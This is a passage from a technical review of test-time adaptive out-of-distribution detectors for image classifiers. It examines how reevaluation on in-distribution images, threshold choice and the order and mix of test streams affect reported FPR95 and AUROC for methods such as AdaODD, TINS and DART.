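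Textures hardly needed adaptation. The detector that stored nothing already had an FPR95 of 11.56%, and the best setting reduced it to 7.13%.

### Variants that looked better on FPR95 alone

Some versions of AdaODD scored well on outliers only because they rejected too many ID images. Zhang and colleagues tried combining the weighted scores from the k neighbours by taking the average, the median, or the k-th highest score. The k-th highest score gave the lowest FPR95 on the CIFAR-10 benchmark, but ID reevaluation accuracy was usually below 90%. The median kept ID accuracy high but detected outliers poorly. The researchers chose the average as a compromise.

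This pattern follows from the weights. Suppose an ID image has 50 neighbours at about the same distance and one of them is a stored outlier with weight 5. The average weighted distance rises by only 8%, and the median does not change until more than half of the neighbours are stored outliers. But the k-th score is the lowest of the 50, so a single stored outlier multiplies it by five, which is enough to make the detector flag most images. Using the k-th score therefore works well for outliers, which soon have stored outliers among their neighbours, but it works badly for any ID image that has even one.

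Normalisation, which scales each feature vector to length 1, is a similar case. With CIFAR-10 as the ID dataset and outliers from LSUN, a collection of scene photographs, leaving out normalisation made FPR95 slightly better but ID reevaluation accuracy much lower. A tester who looked only at FPR95 would have dropped the step. On ImageNet, leaving it out worsened both measures, raising the average FPR95 by 66.2 points and reducing ID accuracy.

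The paper contains no such comparison for the rival detectors, which Zhang and colleagues adapted by retraining the network during the test to widen the gap between ID images and flagged images, using three existing scores. Over four datasets, the nearest-neighbour version had an average FPR95 of 20.76%, against 25.74% without retraining and 7.17% for AdaODD. The paper describes all three retrained versions as better than the originals, but the one based on an energy score, calculated from the classifier's outputs, was slightly worse on average (38.91% against 36.84%). Without ID reevaluation, it is impossible to tell which of them gained detections by raising more false alarms.

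### Shuffled, sequential and pooled streams

Zhang and colleagues also tested a mixed stream, in which CIFAR-10 validation images and images from one OOD dataset arrived in random order. In two further runs they kept the stream all-OOD but used four datasets. One run presented the datasets one after another without clearing the bank, and the other pooled them into a single stream. The figures are FPR95 in per cent. iSUN is another collection of scenes.

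| Detector and stream | SVHN | LSUN | iSUN | Textures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen nearest-neighbour detector | 24.53 | 25.29 | 25.55 | 27.57 |
| AdaODD, one OOD dataset | 2.17 | 5.80 | 4.90 | 15.82 |
| AdaODD, ID and OOD shuffled | 2.32 | 5.48 | 4.87 | 14.97 |
| AdaODD, OOD datasets in sequence | 2.17 | 5.37 | 2.10 | 3.83 |
| AdaODD, OOD datasets pooled | 1.13 | 5.17 | 2.59 | 5.69 |

Shuffling made almost no difference. FPR95 rose slightly on SVHN and fell slightly on the other three datasets. If AdaODD's low error rates had depended on an uninterrupted run of outliers, shuffling should have raised them much more. Zhang and colleagues say that mixing does no harm because the detector adds only high-confidence ID images, which improve the nearest-neighbour search.

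The threshold changed too, which complicates the result. In the standard test, λ came from ID images outside the training set. For the shuffled streams, Zhang and colleagues set it on CIFAR-10's training images so that the detector would not have seen the ID test images in advance. This was a sensible precaution, but the network has already fitted the training images, and their vectors make up the initial bank. They are therefore likely to score higher than new ID images, which would make λ too strict. When Balachandran measured this effect with other feature sets, a threshold set on training data to flag 10% of ID inputs flagged 19.4% of new ones.

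A stricter λ lowers FPR95 whether or not the detector adapts, so the small improvements on three datasets may have nothing to do with mixing. But a stricter λ can hardly explain the whole gain, because a frozen detector would have to flag about 37% of ID images to reduce its FPR95 on SVHN from 24.53% to 2.32%, under the same assumption of normal scores with equal spread. The paper does not report the share of ID images that AdaODD accepted in the shuffled streams, which would have settled the question.

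Each stream combined an OOD dataset with the ID validation images, so outliers were not rare either, and a good detector's "OOD" pseudo-labels would mostly have been right. Balachandran later tested an "AdaODD-style" memory on streams with few outliers and found mild losses in AUROC, but that memory stored only supposed ID inputs, which left out AdaODD's weighted outliers.

The largest changes came from combining OOD datasets. On Textures, FPR95 fell from 15.82% to 3.83% when the detector had already processed SVHN, LSUN and iSUN. Zhang and colleagues conclude that examples from one OOD distribution help the detector to recognise others, which is plausible because those three datasets may contain images that resemble some textures. But a bank of weighted outliers from three datasets could also have made the detector more likely to reject any image, including ID ones, and these streams contained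 no ID images that would have shown this effect. The paper reports no reevaluation after the full sequence.

AUTO, tested with ID images present, gained much less from earlier outliers than AdaODD did. Yang and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-100 and let it adapt to LSUN before testing it on Places. Its FPR95 on Places was 51.75%, compared with 52.35% when it started on Places. The detectors and datasets differ too much for a direct comparison, so this result does not show that AdaODD's gain was spurious.

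In a last variation, Zhang and colleagues added noise to the CIFAR-10 images in the stream. FPR95 stayed within 0.2 points of the original results on all four OOD datasets, at low and high noise levels. They infer that such changes in the ID data matter relatively little. But FPR95 does not measure the most obvious risk, which is that the detector will flag noisy ID images as OOD.

### The log-ratio test

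When the detector had to label its own outliers, the log-ratio score from the last section did as badly on FPR95 as it had on AUROC. Zhang and colleagues report an average FPR95 of 0.91% with true outliers and 99.77% with self-labelled ones. Across datasets, the self-labelled figure ranged only from 99.67% on Textures to 99.85% on SVHN.

The formula shows how a filling store could cause this without any wrong labels. Roughly, the score is

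S(x) = (distance to stored outliers) − (distance to ID examples).

The first term is zero while the store is empty. Suppose the tester records the ID scores at this stage, as in the standard order. An ID image that lies 0.3 from its ID neighbours then scores −0.3. Later, when the store has filled with true outliers, a new outlier lies 0.5 from them and 0.6 from the ID examples, so it scores −0.1 and appears more ID than the ID image.

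The two images would rank correctly if the detector scored both at the end. If the ID image lies 0.6 from the stored outliers, its score would then be 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3, well above −0.1. The problem does not arise when the store contains true outliers from the beginning, because the scores of both kinds of image then include the first term.

If this is what happened, the test order made a potentially useful score look worthless. In AdaODD the same order helps the detector, because its stored outliers can lower later scores. Running the ID images again with the filled store would show whether the log-ratio score had really failed, but Zhang and colleagues report that check only for AdaODD.

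## How to design and read a reevaluation

Re-testing a system on old data is an established procedure in continual learning, the study of networks that learn one task after another. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, tested a network on every task each time it finished learning one, using test images that it never trained on. If R(i, j) is the accuracy on task j after the network has learned task i, and there are T tasks, they define

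backward transfer = the average of R(T, j) − R(j, j) over all tasks j before the last.

A negative value means that later learning has reduced performance on earlier tasks. With one old task (accepting ID images) and one new one (the OOD stream), the formula reduces to the acceptance rate after adaptation minus the rate before it. For AdaODD on ImageNet with γ = 1.0, that is 93.1 − 95.0, or −1.9 percentage points.

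A method can reach a value of zero and still perform poorly. When Lopez-Paz and Ranzato trained a separate small network for each of 20 tasks with rotated handwritten digits, nothing could be forgotten, but average accuracy was only 0.56, against 0.86 for their own method. AdaODD with γ = ∞ also loses no ID images, because it stores nothing and therefore doesn't learn.

The −1.9 points also depend on which ID images the tester uses, whether adaptation is on or off, what the threshold is, and when in the stream the check is run.

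### Which ID images to run again

With γ = ∞, AdaODD is a frozen detector, and its ID reevaluation accuracy on ImageNet is 95.00%. A threshold that accepts 95% of one set of images normally accepts slightly more or less of another. If Zhang and colleagues had set the threshold on half of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images and reevaluated the detector on the other half, its accuracy would typically have differed from 95% by about 0.2 points. The 95.00% figure suggests that they reevaluated it on the same images they used to set the threshold.

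This is not proof, because the individual accuracies in the paper all appear to be rounded to a tenth of a point, and a separate set would give 95.0% about one time in five. But the paper's switch to a training-set threshold for the shuffled streams also suggests that there was no separate set, since the switch would not have been needed if there were one.

If the reevaluation reuses the images that set the threshold, acceptance starts at 95% by construction, so any departure from 95% comes from adaptation. But the result is weak evidence about new ID images. Balachandran measured a training-set threshold that flagged 19.4% of new ID inputs instead of 10%. With a threshold like that, a tester who re-ran test images could find acceptance nine points too low before the detector had adapted at all. No standard correction would fix this, because the false alarm rate ranged from 1.3 to 2.2 times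 the target across the feature families he tested.

The safer design uses one ID set for the threshold and another for the check. The tester runs the second set through the detector before and after adaptation and reports the difference. The tester should not use this set to choose settings such as γ and κ. The detector should also not store it in memory, because an image stored on the first pass would be at distance zero from its own copy on the second.

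Sampling error is small for a set as large as ImageNet's. With n images and an acceptance rate p, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), or 0.11 points for 50,000 images and a rate of 93.1%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 92.9% to 93.3%, so chance does not explain the loss of 1.9 points. Comparing the same images before and after is even more precise, because only images whose decision changed add uncertainty. If every change was from "accept" to "flag", the standard error of the loss is 0.06 points.

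These figures account for the choice of ID images but not the choice of stream. AdaODD's acceptance after adaptation ranged from 92.7% to 93.9% across the four OOD datasets, a spread about ten times the standard error. The order of images within a dataset may also matter. *Efficient Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting* repeated its adaptation with ten random orders, and the standard deviation of accuracy on corrupted images was 0.1 to 0.3 points. This suggests that order has little effect on its method, EATA, but a detector that builds up a memory from its own predictions could be more sensitive.

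### Adaptation switched off or left on

If the tester freezes the detector before the re-run, it scores every ID image in the same state, so the order of the images doesn't matter. If adaptation stays on, the detector's state changes during the re-run, and the result partly measures how quickly the detector recovers.

The EATA experiments left adaptation on while measuring accuracy on clean images. Even the reference accuracy, measured before the network saw any corrupted images, came from a network that was adapting with Tent. This is a reasonable way to test whether a classifier will work once normal images return, but a poor way to look for label leakage, because a detector that keeps adapting during the re-run can undo the changes that would reveal the leakage.

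The rule in the Gaussian example that estimates π from its own recent verdicts does exactly this. After several blocks of outliers, its cutoff had fallen to −0.33, so a frozen re-run would report an acceptance rate of 37%. With adaptation on, the rule updates its estimate of π after each block of ID values:

| Block of ID values | Cutoff | ID values accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.33 | 37% |
| 2 | 1.06 | 85% |
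| 3 | 1.64 | 95% |
| 4 | 2.13 | 98% |
| 5 onwards | none: flag nothing | 100% |

Over 50 blocks the average is 98%, which is better than the 95% before the OOD stream. But the detector has not recovered, because once it flags nothing, its estimate of π stays at zero and it will accept every later outlier.

Tests of online continual learning had a similar weakness. In these tests, a network predicts the label of each new image, then receives the true label and learns from it. In *Rapid Adaptation in Online Continual Learning*, Hammoud, Prabhu and colleagues (2023) built a "blind" classifier that receives no images and repeats the last true label. On a stream of landmark photographs with 10,788 classes, it was right 50% of the time, because consecutive photographs often have the same label. A detector has only its own decisions to learn from, not true labels, so it can exploit a run of inputs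 of the same kind only if its score is good enough to get most of them right.

Hammoud and colleagues proposed testing on images far enough ahead in the stream that recent labels no longer help. They also tested networks on earlier data. One network, designed to overfit recent images, reached 82% accuracy on the next images in the landmark stream and 5% on earlier ones. A frozen re-run is equivalent to their test on earlier data.

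Leaving adaptation on can also make a detector look worse. With γ = 1.0, AdaODD stores every image it flags as an outlier. If it flagged 6.9% of 50,000 ID images during the re-run, about 3,450 would enter the bank with ten times the normal weight and lower the scores of similar ID images. So the ID reevaluation accuracy to report is the one measured with the detector frozen. A second re-run with adaptation on, starting from a saved copy of the same state, is useful if the tester plots acceptance block by block instead of averaging it.

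### The old threshold or a new one

A re-run at the old threshold measures the false alarms users would get. It does not show whether the detector has become better at telling ID from OOD inputs, because a detector can reject more of both.

For example, AdaODD's FPR95 on ImageNet is 15.97%, but after adaptation the threshold accepts 93.1% of ID images instead of the 95% that the name implies. The 93.1% also comes from the detector's final state, while the 15.97% is an average over all the states from the first outlier to the last, including early ones with almost no outliers in the bank.

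To measure FPR95 and AUROC on the same detector state, the tester freezes the adapted detector and scores a held-out ID set. The new threshold is the score that 95% of these images reach. The tester then scores a second ID set and a set of OOD images. FPR95 is the share of OOD images at or above the new threshold, and AUROC is computed by comparing the OOD scores with those of the second ID set. The tester also uses the second ID set to check that the threshold accepts about 95% of ID images.

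The OOD images must be new to the detector too. In AdaODD, an outlier reused from the stream would match its own copy in the bank at distance zero, which would raise its score and make it look more like an ID image. A detector that updates its weights would probably score these outliers too low, since it has already trained on them to lower their scores. A tester can avoid both errors by setting aside part of each OOD dataset before the stream begins.

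In the toy example with five CIFAR-10 images and five house numbers, the final state subtracts 0.5 from every score, so the new threshold is −0.10 instead of 0.40. With this threshold, the detector accepts all five CIFAR-10 images and two of the five house numbers. FPR95 returns to the frozen detector's 40%, and the apparent gain disappears.

AdaODD's gain would probably shrink but not disappear. If ID and OOD scores follow normal distributions with equal spread, loosening the threshold to raise ID acceptance from 93.1% to 95% would raise the average FPR95 on ImageNet from 16% to about 20%, still far below the frozen detector's 54%. On Places, where ID acceptance was 92.7%, FPR95 would rise from 34% to about 41%. These estimates are rough. The tenfold weights may have stretched the lower end of the ID scores, in which case the threshold would have to move further and FPR95 would be higher.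 But the final state has more stored outliers than the average state in the stream, which should make it better at detecting new ones.

Once a detector is in use, setting a new threshold requires either fresh inputs known to be ID or a method that needs no labels. Balachandran proposes a method that sets the threshold from the unlabelled stream, using a cautious estimate of the share of outliers. It kept false alarms within the 10% target in all 1,695 test runs affected by drift in the ID data, but it typically caught only 67% as many outliers as a threshold set with full knowledge of the labels. A tester should also report the result at the old threshold, since the new one may not be available in practice.

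### One reading or several

A single re-run at the end can miss damage that occurs earlier. De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2022), in *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning*, trained a network on 20 image-classification tasks in sequence while it replayed some stored examples from earlier tasks. Its average accuracy at the end was 32.9%. When they tested it after every update, its lowest accuracy on each earlier task averaged 0.5%, but accuracy partly recovered before the next scheduled test. With a test every 1,000 updates, the lowest accuracies averaged 3.6%, so even fairly frequent tests missed some of the drop.

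A detector's ID acceptance could dip in the same way, for example if it lowers all scores at first and later adjusts a margin to compensate. The outliers that arrived during the dip would still count as detections in the final FPR95. To catch this, the tester can save copies of the detector at intervals along the OOD stream, freeze them and run the held-out ID images through each one. The original never receives these images, so the check doesn't affect its results on the stream.

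Each reading can use fewer images than the final one. De Lange and colleagues used 1,000 per task. At an acceptance rate of 95%, that gives a standard error of 0.7 percentage points, which matters if the tester reports the worst reading. Even if the true rate stayed at 95%, the lowest of 20 independent readings would be about 93.7% on average. The tester can remove most of this noise by using the same 1,000 images each time and comparing the detector's decision on each image with its decision before adaptation.

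If the stream contains several OOD datasets, the tester must also decide whether to reset the detector between them. The EATA experiments tested both with and without resets. Tent's forgetting was much more severe without them, so resetting the detector before each dataset and reevaluating it afterwards would have understated forgetting in long-term use.

### False alarms and detections in use

A loss of 1.9 points looks negligible next to a 38-point improvement in FPR95, but a detector in use may receive far more ID inputs than outliers. Suppose 10,000 inputs include 100 outliers, and the detectors perform as they did on ImageNet:

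| | Frozen (γ = ∞) | Adapted (γ = 1.0) |
|---|---|---|
| ID inputs wrongly flagged, of 9,900 | 495 | about 683 |
| Outliers detected, of 100 | about 46 | about 84 |
| Share of flagged inputs that are outliers | 8.5% | 11% |

Adaptation brings 38 more detections and 188 more false alarms, or about five false alarms for each extra detection. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much a missed outlier matters compared with a false alarm. If a person reviews each flagged scan in a hospital, finding one more unfamiliar disease would be well worth five extra reviews. At π = 0.1%, the ratio rises to about 50 false alarms per extra detection, and at π = 10% it falls to less than one for every two extra detections. Under the same normal approximation as before, a frozen detector could also catch 84 of the 100 outliers, but it would flag about 2,900 ID inputs.

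All this assumes that the gain carries over to a stream with 1% outliers, which reevaluation does not test. On the ImageNet streams, every image that AdaODD stored as an outlier was one. With 1% outliers, it would begin by flagging roughly eleven ID images for every outlier, and with γ = 1.0 it would store them all with ten times the normal weight. The adapted detector might then find fewer than 84 outliers and raise more than 683 false alarms. *TINS* describes the same risk for its own memory, where ID images with low scores can enter the bank of negatives and blur the boundary between ID and OOD.

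No version of the re-run can test whether the detector would have built a good memory from a stream that also contained ID images. The ID images arrive after the detector has built its memory from correctly labelled outliers, so the re-run measures only how well the detector handles ID images once it has a good memory.

### What a pass or a failure means

Reevaluation is very good at exposing detectors that give every input the same verdict. A detector that flags every input as OOD after the threshold phase has an FPR95 of zero and an ID reevaluation accuracy of zero. Reevaluation is also good at exposing drift that lasts until the end of the stream, such as the counter's drift in the theory section.

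Reevaluation on ID data can miss leakage within a batch, as in the batch-normalised model that Song and colleagues tested. If ID images return in batches of their own, their scores are normal, even though the earlier OOD scores depended on batches made up of outliers. Finding this leakage requires batches that mix ID and OOD images. *A Closer Look at In-Distribution vs. Out-of-Distribution Accuracy* (2026) found that existing adaptation methods were highly sensitive to such batches, but largely insensitive to runs of OOD-only batches between ID ones.

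A detector can also accept in-distribution images that its classifier now mislabels, for example by calling a truck a bird. When Yang and colleagues tried a version of AUTO that learned only from supposed outliers, its accuracy in classifying CIFAR-100 images fell from 77.51% to 65.92%. For detectors that change the network's weights, it therefore makes sense to record the predicted classes during the same re-run. AdaODD does not change the network, so its predictions cannot change.

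A fall in acceptance does not prove leakage, because a stricter cutoff may be the right response to a stream with many outliers when ID and OOD inputs overlap. Recomputing FPR95 and AUROC from the final state distinguishes a stricter cutoff from a gain in discrimination. In the table, "better" and "no better" are relative to the frozen detector.

| ID acceptance (frozen re-run, old threshold) | Metrics recomputed from the final state | Conclusion |
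|---|---|---|
| Near 95% | Better | The detector learned to separate these ID and OOD images. Whether it would do so on a mixed stream is unknown. |
| Near 95% | No better | The reported gain did not last or does not extend to new outliers. Batch effects and temporary drift are possible causes. |
| Well below 95% | Better | The detector learned something and also became stricter. The recomputed FPR95 should replace the reported one. |
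| Well below 95% | No better | The reported gain came from rejecting more inputs of both kinds. |
| Well above 95% | Better | Scores drifted upwards, and the standard test may have understated the gain. |

AdaODD's published ImageNet results probably belong in the third row, but Zhang and colleagues do not report the recomputed metrics needed to check this.

### Control runs

For some of the remaining doubts, the most useful control is a shuffled stream, with the same ID and OOD images in random order and the same threshold as in the standard test. Drift then affects both kinds of image about equally. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato included a comparable run as a reference. A single network reached an average accuracy of 0.83 when they shuffled the examples from all 20 digit tasks, and 0.53 when the tasks arrived one after another. For a detector, the tester should report the share of ID images accepted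 in the shuffled stream next to FPR95, because a detector that rejects too many images will otherwise still look good.

In a reversed run, the outliers come first and the ID images second. With the drift of one standard deviation from the theory section, AUROC drops from 0.76 in the standard order to 0.24 in the reversed one. A large gap between the two orders is a sign of drift. If the detector does not adapt during the threshold phase, this control needs no extra computation. The reversed run is then identical to the standard OOD stream followed by a re-run with adaptation on, so the tester can calculate the reversed run's AUROC from scores already recorded. The reversed run has the same blind spot, since a detector that follows its recent verdicts can recover during the long run of ID images.

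An all-ID stream tests the opposite extreme, in which every "OOD" pseudo-label is wrong. Balachandran points out that a batch containing only ID inputs forces some detectors to add its most unusual members to their store of outliers, which makes them more likely to add similar ID inputs later. A frozen re-run after an OOD stream cannot reveal this, because by then the store is full of true outliers. The tester should look for a false alarm rate that climbs above 5% as the stream goes on.

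A falling rate may not be a good sign either. On an all-ID stream, the rule that estimates π from its own verdicts flags 5% of the first block, less than 2% of the second and nothing after that, and by the end it would accept outliers too. The tester can detect this by freezing the detector at the end of the stream and running a set of outliers through it, instead of the ID data used in ID reevaluation.

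## Experiments that vary the mix and order of test data

If a detector's gain came from label leakage, the gain should grow as outliers make up more of the stream, and it should depend on whether the ID or the OOD images arrive first. Several papers from 2026 vary the proportion of outliers or the order of the images. They do this mainly to show how robust a method is, but the results are also relevant to leakage.

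### Mixed batches and bursts of outliers

In *A Closer Look at In-Distribution vs. Out-of-Distribution Accuracy*, Li and Shelhamer study classifiers that adapt to corrupted photographs of known classes and should also reject images of unknown classes. The ID images were ImageNet photographs with severe noise, blur or other corruption, and the OOD images were equally corrupted pictures of objects outside ImageNet's classes. The network processed 15 kinds of corruption in turn without being reset. In one experiment, each batch of 64 images was 25%, 50% or 75% OOD. In another, each batch was all ID or all OOD, with one, two or three OOD batches between consecutive ID batches.

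The methods differ in what they do with supposed outliers. Tent trains the network to make more confident predictions on every image. UniEnt sorts each batch into supposed ID and OOD images, then makes the network more confident about the ID group and less confident about the OOD group. OSTTA skips images on which confidence drops after an update, and SAR skips those with very uncertain predictions.

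Longer bursts brought only minor declines, so Li and Shelhamer conclude that mixing matters much more than bursts. However, the two experiments cover different ranges. If all batches are the same size, one OOD batch per ID batch makes the stream 50% OOD and three make it 75%, so the results can be compared at equal OOD shares. Each cell gives the accuracy in classifying ID images, followed by AUROC.

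| Method | 25%, mixed | 50%, mixed | 50%, bursts | 75%, mixed | 75%, bursts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tent | 7.2%, 0.452 | 5.6%, 0.427 | 5.7%, 0.385 | 4.0%, 0.392 | 4.8%, 0.345 |
| UniEnt | 36.7%, 0.472 | 35.5%, 0.501 | 35.7%, 0.503 | 32.4%, 0.536 | 32.5%, 0.506 |
| OSTTA | 40.1%, 0.438 | 38.3%, 0.430 | 37.8%, 0.441 | 35.0%, 0.419 | 35.1%, 0.388 |
| SAR | 29.6%, 0.414 | 26.3%, 0.410 | 13.9%, 0.404 | 18.4%, 0.438 | 19.2%, 0.367 |

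Between 50% and 75%, UniEnt's accuracy falls by 3.1 points in mixed batches and 3.2 in bursts, and OSTTA's falls by 3.3 and 2.7. For these two methods, the apparent difference between mixing and bursts arises mostly because the first experiment covers a wider range. SAR is the exception, with an erratic result in the shortest bursts.

At 75% OOD, by contrast, AUROC was lower in bursts than in mixed batches for eight of the nine adaptive versions that Li and Shelhamer tested, by 0.007 to 0.071. The kind of leakage that favours detectors in the standard test would have raised it. A likely cause is that most of these methods make the network more confident, so a run of outliers raises the scores of outliers. A detector that drifts towards "ID" does worse on an all-OOD stream. In the bursts of two batches, Li and Shelhamer found that the training loss fell during the first pass over OOD images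 by an average of 0.018 for OOD images and 0.004 for ID images, although individual changes varied far more than that.

They also write that every detection metric got worse as the OOD share rose. That is wrong for UniEnt, whose AUROC rose from 0.472 to 0.536 in mixed batches. Leakage could explain the rise, but so could ordinary learning from more outliers, and these data can't separate the two. There was also little room for a decline. The frozen network's AUROC was 0.435, worse than chance, so its confidence did not reliably indicate which images were outliers.

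A more informative test used an easier pairing, with corrupted CIFAR-10 images and equally corrupted images of house numbers in equal parts. UniEnt raised AUROC from the frozen network's 0.779 to 0.872 and cut FPR95 from 79% to 61%, while Tent lowered AUROC to 0.700. Each batch contained both kinds of image, so shifting every score equally could not have produced UniEnt's gain.

The same experiment shows that pseudo-labels become unreliable when a stream contains ID images. When each method used its own rule to recognise outliers, UniEnt detected 77% of the house numbers, OSTTA 53% and SAR 9%.

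### Fewer outliers, and none

In *Mitigating the ID-OOD Tradeoff in Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested their method, ROSETTA, on streams with fewer outliers. ROSETTA sorts each batch as UniEnt does, then turns the feature vectors of supposed ID images towards their class average. It shrinks the feature vectors of supposed outliers instead of making the network uncertain about those images.

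Their main tests used batches of 100 ID and 100 OOD images. In a further experiment they used only one OOD image for every five ID images, which makes π about 17%. The ID dataset for this experiment is corrupted CIFAR-10 in the text but corrupted CIFAR-100 in the table. The table is probably right, because its results for equal numbers of ID and OOD images match the main CIFAR-100 results for several methods.

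The measure here is the open-set classification rate (OSCR), where higher is better. It is the share of ID images that the system both accepts and classifies correctly, averaged over thresholds that let through different shares of outliers.

| Method | OSCR at π = 17% | OSCR at π = 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen network | 40.0 | 39.9 |
| Tent | 47.7 | 42.2 |
| UniEnt | 56.8 | 56.3 |
| ROSETTA | 56.6 | 56.8 |

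UniEnt and ROSETTA kept nearly all of their advantage over the frozen network when outliers became less common. This is good evidence that their gains don't depend on a large share of outliers, at least down to one outlier in every six images. It is weaker evidence about outlier detection alone, because OSCR also rises when the network classifies corrupted ID images more accurately.

Zhao and colleagues then ran the all-ID control from the last section, removing the outliers so that every "OOD" pseudo-label was wrong. UniEnt+, a variant of UniEnt that weights images by how likely they are to be outliers, classified 40.0% of the corrupted ImageNet images correctly, down from 46.9% of the ID images in the main test, where half the images were outliers. UniEnt fell from 47.5% to 44.5% and ROSETTA from 48.0% to 47.0%, while Tent, which has no outlier detection, stayed at about 46%. Apparently,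 a method that always splits images into two groups will treat some ID images as outliers when there are no real ones.

The penalty did not appear on a smaller set of corrupted ImageNet classes, where all three methods that look for outliers did better than Tent on the all-ID stream, by about 3 points. Zhao and colleagues report only classification accuracy for these streams, so the results don't show how many ID images the methods would have flagged.

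Entropy measures how uncertain the network's prediction is. Even with the best cutoff, chosen using the true labels, sorting images by entropy was correct for only 76% of images for corrupted CIFAR-10 and 67% for corrupted ImageNet, so many pseudo-labels based on it would be wrong.

### ID first, OOD first or shuffled

The most direct test of order is in the appendix of *TINS*. Its default stream mixes ImageNet images with one of four OOD datasets in random order. One further run presented all the ID images first, as in the standard test, and another presented all the OOD images first. The figures are FPR95 in per cent, averaged over the four datasets. NegLabel is a frozen detector with a fixed bank of negative labels, and InterNeg is an earlier adaptive detector.

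| Detector | Shuffled | ID first | OOD first |
|---|---|---|---|
| NegLabel | 25.40 | 25.40 | 25.40 |
| InterNeg | 14.04 | 4.08 | 9.11 |
| TINS | 6.72 | 3.55 | 5.57 |

Compared with a shuffled stream, the standard order reduced TINS's FPR95 by nearly half and InterNeg's by 71%. This wasn't due to chance, since the average for TINS varied by only about 0.1 points across three random orders. The standard order also concealed most of the difference between the two adaptive detectors, reducing it from 7.3 points to 0.5.

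The paper presents these runs as evidence of robustness because TINS does best in every order. But the size of InterNeg's improvement over NegLabel depends on the order. InterNeg removes 84% of NegLabel's errors in the standard order and 45% on a shuffled stream, a difference that a researcher who tested only in the standard order would have missed.

Downward drift should help when ID images come first and hurt when they come last, so it can explain why both detectors did better with ID first, but not why they also did better with OOD first than on the shuffled stream. A block of outliers may help because it fills the bank with descriptions of true outliers, whereas a shuffled stream mixes in ID images. Pure batches may also matter, since TINS stores what it learns from an image before giving that image its final score. The three runs do not separate these causes.

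The results on shuffled streams support a real gain. TINS's 6.72% is far below the frozen detector's 25.40%, and the drift in these streams affects in-distribution and out-of-distribution images alike.

A second experiment in the appendix varies the ratio of ID to OOD images. It combines 10,000 OOD images from SUN, the collection of scenes, with between 200 and 500,000 ID images.

| ID images per OOD image | OOD share π | TINS's FPR95 |
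|---|---|---|
| 1/50 | 98% | 2.25% |
| 1/5 | 83% | 2.13% |
| 1 | 50% | 2.47% |
| 5 | 17% | 2.65% |
| 10 | 9% | 3.48% |
| 50 | 2% | 12.22% |

FPR95 barely changes as π falls from 98% to 17%, which would not happen if the detector relied on abundant outliers. It then rises to 12.22% when only one image in 51 is an outlier. InterNeg follows a similar pattern, with FPR95 rising from 3.80% at the top of the table to 15.66% at the bottom.

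Rarity does not fully explain the increase at the bottom, because the stream also became much longer. TINS's bank holds 2,000 learned descriptions, so 0.4% of the 500,000 ID images would be enough to fill it. The ID images also came from ImageNet's training set, from which TINS had already taken 16 images per class to build its representation of each class. A cleaner experiment would keep the stream's length fixed and draw the ID images from a separate set.

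### A detector that expects two groups

DART, a detector from Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking the Discriminative Axis*, works on streams that contain both kinds of image from the beginning. It keeps two prototypes, one average feature vector for supposed ID images and one for supposed outliers. If a new image lies at distance a from the ID prototype and b from the OOD prototype, its score is

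S(x) = 1 − a/(a + b),

which is 1 at the ID prototype and 0 at the OOD prototype. DART computes this score at several layers of the network and averages the results.

For each batch, DART splits the images into two groups by score, averages the feature vectors in each group, and moves each prototype a fifth of the way towards its group's average. The first batch has no prototypes yet, so DART splits it by the classifier's confidence.

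Lee and colleagues usually tested on 100 batches, each with 100 ID and 100 OOD images, and averaged the AUROC and FPR95 computed within each batch. This removes the main artefact of the standard test, because the detector is in nearly the same state when it scores images from the same batch, so its slow drift cannot separate ID from OOD images. On uncorrupted ImageNet images with five OOD datasets, DART's FPR95 was 15.95%, against 44.64% for the plain confidence score and 35.01% for the best other detector.

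Computing FPR95 in this way resets the threshold for every batch using the true ID images, so the result doesn't measure how many false alarms a fixed threshold would have produced.

Lee and colleagues also varied the share of outliers, with ImageNet as ID and iNaturalist's plants and animals as OOD:

| OOD share π | 90% | 80% | 50% | 30% | 20% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPR95 | 32.31% | 20.15% | 14.29% | 12.45% | 23.02% | 68.57% |
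| AUROC | 0.847 | 0.948 | 0.965 | 0.968 | 0.939 | 0.703 |

DART performs best near the middle of the range of ID/OOD mixes and worse at both ends. An all-OOD stream would therefore not help DART, because it would have to treat some of the outliers as ID.

The rule that splits each batch helps to explain this. DART uses Otsu's method, which chooses the cut that maximises

(share in group 1) × (share in group 2) × (difference between the group means)².

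The product of the two shares is largest when the groups are equal, so the method tends to divide a large group rather than isolate a small one. Suppose that ID scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, and that every outlier scores exactly 3 below its mean. Maximising the formula gives these results:

| OOD share π | ID images in the "OOD" group | "OOD" pseudo-labels that are correct |
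|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9% | 92% |
| 10% | 23% | 32% |
| 1% | 48% | 2% |

The outliers are equally easy to recognise in all three rows. But when there are few outliers, most images in the "OOD" group are ID images, so the OOD prototype moves closer to them.

The few-shot methods that Veilleux and colleagues tested had a similar weakness when class proportions changed. Otsu's method doesn't require equal groups, but a benchmark with 100 images of each kind in every batch suits it very well.

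Lee and colleagues improved DART's results on rare outliers by giving it five balanced batches at the start and making later updates smaller, so that each prototype moved only a twentieth of the way. FPR95 at 10% outliers fell from 68.57% to 14.00%, and even at 1% outliers it was 30.18%. This suggests that DART can keep a good separation between the groups once it has one.

The balanced batches are unlabeled but still carry information about the labels. With the usual batch size, the detector starts with 500 outliers, as many as it would otherwise get from 50,000 images at π = 1%. Someone deploying it would have to find those outliers first. The experiment therefore tests whether DART can keep what it has learned, not whether it can learn from rare outliers.

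Pseudo-labels can also fail when the two groups are far apart. Lee and colleagues corrupted the ID images severely and the OOD images mildly, and in two cases AUROC fell to 0.003 and 0.004. DART had separated the two groups almost perfectly but labeled nearly all the ID images as OOD and the outliers as ID. Lee and colleagues suspect that the severely corrupted images received lower confidence scores than the outliers, so a routine for detecting swapped prototypes, which relies on confidence, did not correct the error.

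Another experiment changes too much to isolate the effect of composition. Lee and colleagues ran DART on one image at a time after a warm-up with equal numbers of ID and OOD images. With 200 warm-up images, AUROC on Places was 0.761, compared with 0.963 in the batched test. But they also had to change the update rule, and they computed a single AUROC over the entire stream instead of one per batch. Drift between early and late images could have lowered the pooled AUROC, so the switch to single images may not explain all of the loss.

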